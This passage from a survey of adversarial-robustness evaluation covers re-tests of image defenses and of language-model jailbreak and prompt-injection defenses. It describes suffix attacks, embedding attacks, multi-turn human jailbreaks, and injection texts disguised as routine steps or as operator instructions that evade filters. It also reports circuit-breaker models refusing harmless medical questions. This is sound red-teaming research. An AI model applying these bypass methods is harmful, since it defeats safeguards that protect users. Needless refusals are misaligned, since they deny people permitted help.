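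For models that do qualify, AutoAttack raises a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks. Black-box attacks beating white-box ones was one of the 2018 warning signs, and this automates the check. The maintainers added it because of Xiao and colleagues' network, on which increasing Square Attack's random restarts from one to 30 cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy any attack has reached, including adaptive attacks from outsiders.

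### Defenses that adapt at test time

The ban on optimisation loops excludes defenses that change the input or the model for each image they classify. Some "purify" the image, changing it step by step so that it looks less like an attack. Others adjust values inside the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of these on CIFAR-10 and found that all nine were less robust than reported. In the table, the fourth column gives the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the defense, and the last gives how many times longer the defended model takes to classify an image. The budget is 8/255 except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

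| Defense | Claimed | Re-measured | Without the defense | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control of inner layers | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Attacking the attack | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Jointly trained purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
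| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the defenses made an already robust classifier easier to fool. The larger gains all came on classifiers with little or no robustness of their own, and the best of these defenses, at 33.7%, was still well below ordinary adversarial training.

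Several inventors had weakened AutoAttack by running it on the plain classifier and then showing the resulting images to the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the model or when the model already gets the image wrong. On a robust classifier it fails most of the time, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. For the neural ODE layer, images transferred this way left accuracy at 60.9%. Croce and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on the plain classifier and kept the altered images even when they had not fooled it, which lowered accuracy to 52.2%. The same default explains why AutoAttack seemed weaker than an older attack on reversal with natural supervision, where accuracy was 67.79% under AutoAttack and 63.83% under the older attack.

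Other evaluations failed because their gradients were inaccurate. The original evaluation of score-based purification used BPDA, treating the purification as the identity function in the backward pass, although the true gradient could be computed. Croce and colleagues used the true gradient and averaged it over 200 random draws. They used BPDA against self-supervised purification, but averaged the gradients computed at every intermediate image, because the identity function approximates a long chain of steps poorly.

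The anti-adversary defense could not have worked as its inventors hoped, because it never changes the label that the classifier predicts. It changes the image to make the classifier more confident in that label, which can only flatten the loss that an attacker would follow. RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defense.

### SABRE and the bug in its evaluation

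SABRE, a defense Diallo and Patras presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, cleans each input before an adversarially trained classifier sees it. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, down from 29% for the previous best defense. Carlini (2024) reduced SABRE's accuracy to 0% in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

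SABRE's evaluation code mistakenly applied BPDA to a cleaning step that was already differentiable, which replaced a useful gradient with a crude approximation. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line. Accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3 then fell below 5% with the original number of attack steps and to 0% with 100 steps.

The inventors had also run AutoAttack, and they called SABRE robust to adaptive attacks because AutoAttack did no better than PGD. A bad gradient explains why the gradient attacks failed, but not why Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, also failed to expose the weakness. Carlini does not address this, and he lists the absence of a gradient-free test among the paper's faults.

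SABRE's published numbers were impossible. It reportedly kept 92.66% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. On a speech dataset, its reported accuracy was higher under the PGD attack (95.68%) than without any attack (83.57%). When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 evaluation checklist and a screenshot of the paper, it identified both problems. SABRE's inventors replied that a grey square might exist without an attack finding it. That is true, but it means their figure measured how well the attack worked rather than how robust the model was.

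They then revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each version with a small edit:

- The first revision rounded the inputs, using a supposedly smooth rounding function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. With BPDA around the rounding, the attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, although Carlini had to train that model himself.
- The next hid a rounding step inside the cleaning network, which made the gradient exactly zero. PGD left accuracy at 90%. Carlini skipped the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test, and accuracy was 0%.
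- The last revision had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, which cut accuracy to 4%. The inventors did not confirm this result.

Diallo and Patras said that by "adaptive attacks" they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that designing new attacks was outside the paper's scope. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

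### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) was harder to dismiss. It gives the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and attaches a classifier to each of several inner layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's top class gets 0, then shifts each class's scores so that its best layer gets 0. It then takes the third-highest score for each class, so one fooled layer cannot decide the answer.

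The paper claimed 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without any adversarial training. It also showed that attacks on the model produce changes that people can interpret. For example, an attack that starts from a blank image and aims for "cat" produces cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, so this suggested that the gradients were sound.

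Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the released code and first reproduced its AutoAttack scores of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The 72% came from larger models that were not public. The team then tested the original evaluation's attack with a method by Zimmermann and colleagues, which replaces the network's last layer with one built so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should always find that example, but this one found it only 60% of the time.

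Two features of the defense masked its gradients. The random noise made the loss surface so jagged that attacks following it got stuck, and CrossMax hid the direction of nearby adversarial examples, probably because the third-highest score can come from a different layer after each small change to the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the real defense. The table shows how accuracy on 100 test images fell as they added each technique.

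| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … averaged over the noise (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

All of these techniques dated from 2020 or earlier. They left 10.9% and 13.6% when combined with a second attack that other team members had developed independently.

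The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the changes could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. He argued that the defense keeps non-trivial robustness against properly bounded attacks. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and for the new version they saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program. The corrected figures are far below the published claim, but they are compatible with Fort's statement, since undefended networks usually fall to 0%.

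### Dummy classes

A dummy-class defense gives the network a second output for every class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has twenty outputs instead of ten. During training, clean cat pictures go to "cat" and adversarially altered ones to "dummy cat". After training, either output counts as "cat". This is meant to avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training, which forces both kinds of picture into the same class.

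AutoAttack scored one such network at 58.61% on CIFAR-10, and Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, brought it to 29.52%. The suite missed the weakness because its attacks have the wrong goal. They try to raise any other output above the correct class:

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

The easiest output to raise is the dummy partner, since training has taught the network to send attacked images there. Suppose the scores for a cat picture are 8 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". An attack that reaches 5 for "cat", 7 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog" has met its goal, but the defense still answers "cat". This is an inconsistent loss of the kind that Tramèr and colleagues had described in 2020, and more steps do not help. To change the final answer, the attacker must beat both outputs, where $K$ is the number of real classes and $y+K$ is the dummy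 partner of $y$:

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Yu and colleagues attacked the two outputs together, with a weight that shifts smoothly towards whichever is higher. Their attack reduced accuracy to 32.01% in 100 steps, while AutoAttack left it at 58.61% after 4,900. A longer version, with 1,000 steps and chosen target classes, reduced accuracy to 29.52%. The accuracy of two other dummy-class networks fell from 50.18% to 39.83% and from 57.18% to 31.32%. The paper's introductory chart gives slightly different figures for the main network (56.80% and 26.42%), but the drop is similar.

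Yu and colleagues say that these defenses strategically exploit a loophole in standard evaluation. Their experiments show that the loophole inflates the defenses' scores, but not that anyone designed the defenses for that purpose.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

A defense can also aim directly at attacks like Square Attack, which see only the model's scores. Such an attack tracks the margin, meaning the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, and keeps a random change if the margin shrinks. Chen and colleagues' defense, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), published in 2022, reports false scores without changing the predicted label. Its first version, AAA-linear, replaces the true margin $L$ with

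$$D(L) = 2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor\,\tau + \tau - L$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, 6 by default. A true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. The attacker therefore throws away the changes that help and keeps those that hurt.

But an attacker who knows this can keep changes that raise the reported margin. After reviewers pointed out the problem, the inventors proposed AAA-sine, whose reported margin follows a wavy curve. They claimed it would withstand adaptive attackers.

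Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated this by having the attacker minimise the reported margin until it stops improving, then maximise it until progress stops again, and keep alternating. One of the two directions is right on any given stretch of the curve. They ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly. On RegNet-Y, AAA-sine kept 61.7% accuracy against the ordinary attack and 41.5% against the alternating one, while AAA-linear fell from 79.9% to 17.5%.

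AAA-sine still made the attack harder, since the same network without a defense kept only 3.1% accuracy against the ordinary attack. But AAA never changes the predicted labels, so neither version protects against an attacker who uses only the labels.

Fu and colleagues proposed a replacement whose reported margin jumps between two lines, so that neither direction is reliable. They tested four tactics against it, and the most effective left RegNet-Y at 66.3%. That tactic sometimes accepts worse changes to escape dead ends, and it is weak even against an undefended model, which it leaves at 61.5%. The 66.3% is therefore little evidence of what a stronger adaptive attack could do. So far, only Fu and colleagues have reported testing the defense.

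### Comparable numbers and a fixed target

Standardisation made published accuracy figures much more reliable for the models it suits. In the 2020 study, reported accuracy was more than 10 points too high for about a quarter of the models without randomness. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in 2021, accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.06 points of accuracy under the best known attack. The small gap is partly due to selection, since these networks used adversarial training, which was already hard to break, and their inventors had tested them with AutoAttack and another strong attack. But readers could now compare defenses without repeating every experiment, and a simple check could expose a paper that relied on a badly tuned PGD attack.

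A new defense can fall outside the assumptions of a public, fixed test, by accident or on purpose. RobustBench's rules exclude the types of defense that had already caused trouble. A dummy-class network would satisfy all three technical conditions because it has ordinary gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. The automatic warning would probably not help, because it compares attacks that all have the same wrong objective. Such a network could stay on the leaderboard with twice its real accuracy until somebody studied how it works and submitted an attack for the other column.

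## Jailbreak defenses for language models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers working on chat models lacked the standard attack suite, public leaderboard and long list of known mistakes that researchers working on image defenses had by then, and the pattern of the years after 2016 repeated. A strong automated attack appeared and several defenses stopped it within months, but researchers had rarely tested these defenses against attacks designed to break them.

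### GCG, an automated suffix attack

Until 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate them had largely failed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after the harmful request. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has started to agree usually goes on to answer.

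With text, the gradient gives only a rough guess at which replacements would help. GCG uses it to shortlist replacements, tries several hundred of them, keeps the best one and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but chose in advance which position in the suffix to change. GCG made the open model Vicuna output an exact harmful sentence 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

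One suffix often works for many requests. Zou and colleagues computed a suffix using 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Meta's Llama 2.

Suffixes computed on open models worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers could not see. The researchers tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful requests and counted a success if any of them worked. GPT-3.5 answered 86.6% of the requests, PaLM 2 66.0%, Claude 1 47.9%, GPT-4 46.9% and Claude 2 2.1%. Without a suffix, GPT-4 answered 8.0% and none of the others more than 2%. Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT output, which may partly explain the high rates on OpenAI's models. Newer models have since replaced all five commercial models.

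### Filters, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM

The first defenses relied on two properties of GCG's suffixes: they look like gibberish, and they depend on an exact sequence of characters.

A perplexity filter uses the first property. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as

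$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Suppose a prompt has 80 such tokens followed by a suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 40, because the ordinary text lowers the average. Some filters therefore compute perplexity for each short stretch of text. With stretches of 20 tokens, the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000.

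A perplexity filter catches GCG because GCG's search does not favor readable suffixes. An attacker who knows about the filter can add readability to the search or switch to an attack that writes ordinary sentences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter can also flag harmless prompts that contain code, web addresses or mathematics, which are naturally improbable.

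*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested paraphrasing, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt before the chat model reads it, and retokenization, which splits tokens into smaller pieces so that the chat model reads the same characters as a different sequence. Both are meant to break up the combination of tokens that makes an adversarial suffix work. Retokenization seems to do little harm to ordinary prompts, probably because models see many misspelled and broken words in training. Paraphrasing can change a prompt in unexpected ways.

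A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the prompt, so if an attacker who knows about the defense puts the attack into the meaning, for instance by using an invented scenario, the attack remains in the paraphrased prompt.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each copy and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each reply as harmful or not, and SmoothLLM returns a reply with the majority label.

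Voting makes a fairly reliable disruption much more reliable. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of defusing the attack, a vote among ten copies, in which a tie counts as safe, succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=5}^{10}\binom{10}{t}\,0.8^t\,0.2^{10-t} \approx 99.4\%$$

If an attacker finds a prompt that survives most random changes, so that each altered copy has only a 30% chance of blocking it, SmoothLLM's vote across the copies succeeds just 15% of the time, less often than a single altered copy would. Robey and colleagues proved a guarantee for SmoothLLM, but it assumes that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters change, so it does not cover an attacker who finds prompts that survive such changes.

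The SmoothLLM paper tested its defense against an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so the paper ran GCG on a differentiable stand-in and tried the resulting suffixes on the real defense. They worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. But the attack still produced GCG suffixes, the kind of input that SmoothLLM's random character changes disrupt.

In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request in ordinary language until the target answers. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate 29-fold on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM changes characters in the prompt, and a language model can still understand a sentence with a few wrong letters, so an attack that works through its meaning often survives. SmoothLLM still did better against PAIR than the other defenses in the comparison, reducing its success rate by 60% across four models,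 compared with 32% for the next best, a perplexity filter.

Robey and colleagues also argued that attacking takes far more queries than defending, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to make a suffix and SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to process a prompt. The comparison doesn't hold for PAIR, an attack that reportedly needs about 20 queries. SmoothLLM also made models less accurate. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

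### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou, who had led the work on GCG, and his colleagues tried to avoid this race between particular attacks and defenses in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024). They pointed out that adversarial training against one attack often does not protect against others. R2D2, a Mistral model trained against GCG, answered 7.8% of harmful requests under GCG but 59.9% under PAIR. They reasoned that attacks take countless forms but the harmful answers depend on similar states inside the model, so a defender who disrupts those states should not need to know the attack.

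Their main method, representation rerouting, retrains the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and correct refusals. A model's representation of a text is the list of numbers that its inner layers compute for each token. Training minimises

$$c_s \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big) + c_r \cdot \|h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\|_2$$

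where $h$ is the representation in the original model, $h'$ the one in the retrained model, $x_s$ a harmful text and $x_r$ a harmless one. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the new representation of harmful text until it has nothing in common with the old one. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so training stops pushing at that point. The second term keeps the representation of harmless text as it was. The weight $c_s$ falls by half during training, while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same value.

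A model that already refuses harmful requests seldom reaches the internal states that the training is meant to disrupt. The team therefore removed the requests from many training examples, leaving only the harmful answers. After retraining, a model that begins a harmful answer tends to start producing gibberish.

Zou and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and automated attacks that language-model researchers use somewhat as image researchers use AutoAttack. They also built Cygnet, a Llama 3 model that combines circuit breakers with other methods. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

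| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling the start of the reply | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Changing the input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
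| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

This was a much broader test than the early suffix defenses had faced, and it included attackers with full access to the model. Scores on capability tests fell by less than 1%, but the model refused more ordinary requests. On a sample of real users' conversations, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) challenged the result for input embeddings. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker who runs the model can change these numbers directly, like the pixels of an image, but with no limit on the size of the change. The failure of an unlimited attack was one of the 2018 warning signs, so success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% looked too low.

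Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack, without tuning any of them:

- They replaced the optimizer, because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size.
- They started the search from a meaningful sentence. The original attack started from a row of identical filler characters, and the model would begin its reply by agreeing, as the attack intended, and then produce more filler.
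- They generated a reply after every five steps, up to 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any of these replies was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. The third raised it to 100% on both. Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 replies is harmful is a harder test for the defense than judging a single reply, but an attacker who runs the model can generate as many replies as they like. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand and found that it was more likely to miss a harmful reply than to flag a harmless one.

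Schwinn and Geisler's attack on circuit breakers also succeeded every time on three models without the defense, so it does not show that circuit breakers are worse than other defenses. The attack requires the model's weights, and Schwinn and Geisler called it unrealistic for models that companies keep private. Their result refutes the claim that circuit breakers resist embedding attacks, but it provides little evidence about attackers who can only type prompts. Evidence on those attackers came from human testing, and in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers again when they re-tested twelve defenses.

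### Attacks by people over several turns

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defenses built on the same Llama 3 model. The defenses were circuit breakers; Cygnet; latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model against disturbances to its internal states; and DERTA, which trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

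The testers used an ordinary chat window and could not see the model's weights or probabilities. A tester had 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to two more testers could try from scratch if the first attempt only partly succeeded or a reviewer rejected it. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged the reply harmful.

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-message attacks, including GCG and PAIR, at their default settings. The middle column counts a request as answered if any of the six worked.

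| Defense | Best single automated attack | All six automated attacks | People, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% (reported by its developers) | not run | 70.4% |

Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks, but human attackers broke it more often. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn. Attackers often asked a series of questions that each seemed harmless but together amounted to the harmful request.

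Li and colleagues warned against using the table to compare people directly with automated attacks, because the people had several turns and some of the automated attacks had the model's weights. Nobody tested the same people with a single message, so the study cannot separate the effect of human skill from the effect of extra turns. The Cygnet figures may also come from different setups. Even so, the testers had less access than several of the automated attacks, and the time limit favored the defenses, since a real attacker usually wants one answer rather than 240 and can spend longer on it.

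The paper introducing circuit breakers stated that it focused on single-turn conversations. The human attacks fall outside that threat model, so they do not disprove the single-turn scores, but they do weaken the broader idea that disrupting harmful states works however an attacker reaches them. The testers' comments suggest one reason the attacks succeeded. Several found that certain terms triggered the gibberish, so other wording often avoided it. The same sensitivity hurt ordinary use, and one tester reported that harmless medical questions could also trigger the gibberish.

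The human testers also recovered knowledge that "unlearning", a different kind of defense, was meant to remove. Li and colleagues retrained the Llama model with this method to remove hazardous biology knowledge, then tested it with 43 questions. People's success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined, although the team gave them more time and used different grading here.

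### Fifteen commercial models in 2026

Later commercial models refuse plain harmful requests more often than those of 2023, but they are still easier to jailbreak over a conversation than with a single message. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single messages and 1,456 conversations, SC Media reported. Cisco calls the attacks prompt injections, but many, such as adopting a persona to get hateful content, are jailbreaks in the sense used here.

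| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 points between their single-message and multi-turn rates. Three Amazon models did worse on single messages than in multi-turn conversations. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%.

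Some of the gap may come from the number of attempts, since the conversations averaged about five messages each. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 3.6% chance of failing on each message, it would fail at least once in five messages about 17% of the time, close to the measured 16.2%. The same calculation gives about 13% for GPT-5.4, well below the measured 24.7%, so for that model the conversation itself probably helped the attacker. The multi-turn figures are also less precise, because each model had only about 100 conversations on average.

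Cisco concluded that companies should add protection outside the model, such as filters and monitoring. It sells security products, so it has an interest in promoting these. Its finding that single-message tests understate the risk does not depend on that advice, and agrees with what Li and colleagues found in 2024 with different attackers and models.

As models get better at refusing on their own, a low attack success rate becomes weaker evidence that an added defense works. If a new model answers 3% of attacked requests without a defense and 2% with one, the low rate is mostly due to the model's training. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, therefore argue for measuring what a defense adds beyond that training. They catalogued 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defenses published since 2022, then tested representative defenses against nine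 attacks on two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. How much a defense helped depended heavily on the model and the attack, and some defenses made the model slower or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Mia and colleagues also studied agents, systems in which a language model plans, stores notes and uses tools such as a web browser. A defense could block the harmful final reply after the agent's plans, memory or use of tools had become unsafe. A success rate based only on final replies would count this as a successful defense.

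## Twelve language-model defenses re-tested in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defenses of language models, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, and got past all twelve. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, Northeastern University, the AI Sequrity Company and LearnPrompting. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many of the image defenses described earlier. The study appeared in August 2026 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference.

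Nasr and colleagues objected that most researchers had tested these defenses with either a fixed list of known attack texts or an automated optimiser that ran with little computing power and took no account of the defense. A system overfitted to known cases is still partly useful in most of machine learning, but it may be useless in security, because an attacker has no reason to stay close to the cases the defender collected.

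### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks in the study follow the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it comes to the goal, selects the best, and updates how it proposes new ones, then repeats. GCG and PAIR already worked this way. The study ran four versions of this loop, with far more effort and with attacks that took the defense into account.

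The gradient form is GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used against only one defense and called brittle.

In the reinforcement-learning form, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It is given the method section of the defense's paper, writes an attack text, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions for each case, or 160 attempts, and then adjusted the attacker's weights so that it would write more texts like the high-scoring ones. The attacker usually did badly at first and improved after a few updates.

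The search form keeps the attacking model's weights fixed and improves the attack texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reads a sample of past attempts with their scores and writes eight new ones. Another model grades each attempt from 1 to 10 and explains the grade. For example, if an attacker controls one entry in a user's calendar and wants the user's assistant to send an email, an attempt that the assistant ignores might score 2, and one that makes it consider the email but decide against it might score 6. A success-or-failure score would treat both as failures, and the search would be little better than random guessing. The program groups the attempts by length and by how unusual they are, and keeps the best in each group so that the search isn't limited to variants of one idea. It stops after 800 queries to the target.

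The last kind of attacker is human. The team ran a contest in which participants typed attack texts into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their texts.

### The twelve results

The team tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated assistant uses tools to handle email, calendars, travel bookings and chat messages. An attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's action. The team used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, leaving out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which it considered less realistic.

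The AgentDojo rows in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the defense added, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. For the Gemini rows, "Earlier rate" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses fixed text. For Meta SecAlign, circuit breakers and Data Sentinel, it is the result reported for the defense before the re-test. A dash marks the two defenses to which neither figure applies.

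| Defense | Family | Benchmark | Earlier rate | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% |
| Robust prompt optimization (RPO) | Prompting | HarmBench | – | bypassed |
| Circuit breakers | Training | HarmBench | 3.8% to 9.8% on average | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Alpaca | – | every case tried |
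| Meta SecAlign | Training | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | OpenPromptInject | almost no attack missed | attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | AgentDojo | 0% | 89% |

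### Defenses in the prompt

The simplest defenses change only the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks external data so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data, so that the model reads the legitimate instruction last. RPO adds a string optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests.

When the team added spotlighting to the Meta SecAlign model, a standard, fixed attack text succeeded 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 99% of the time. Both defenses rely on the model choosing the user's instructions over the attacker's when the two conflict. The successful attack texts avoided a conflict by presenting the attacker's action as a routine step that the assistant had to complete before it could answer the user. An assistant trying to do what the user asked therefore had a reason to take that step.

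### Defenses by training

StruQ and Meta SecAlign both rely on training a model to ignore instructions that arrive in the data. StruQ keeps instructions and data in separate, marked parts of the input. Meta SecAlign is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, trained on injections built from templates in a setting without tools. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers.

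Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker mostly imitated the system's operator, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. The same form of attack had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. This result goes beyond Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack because the attacker could change only the words of the prompt. But the attacker's score included the probability the model assigned to the harmful answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

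Nasr and colleagues compare these results to early attempts to train image classifiers on a fixed set of altered pictures. Those classifiers resisted the pictures they had seen but failed on new ones. Adversarial training recomputes the attacks during training, and none of the three language-model defenses did this with an attacker as strong as those in the study.

### Filter models

A filter is a separate model that reads the input or output and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Filters are appealing because a company can add one to any system without retraining anything. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is not public.

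The search attack used each filter's decision and confidence score as feedback to find texts that passed the filter and still influenced the assistant. Carlini and Wagner had fooled image classifiers and their detectors at the same time in 2017, and the same approach worked here. The attack succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71%. Human attackers also got through, with 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting.

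Many of the successful attack texts look like ordinary office notes, with no harmful content and no open attempt to override the user. Whether such a note is an attack depends on what the user asked for and who wrote the note, and a filter that receives only the note has neither piece of information. A developer could lower the filter's threshold enough to flag these notes, but the filter would then also flag many genuine ones.

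### Secret knowledge

The last two defenses depend on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and instructs it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text because it has probably taken control of the model. Its developers trained the detector against adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none.

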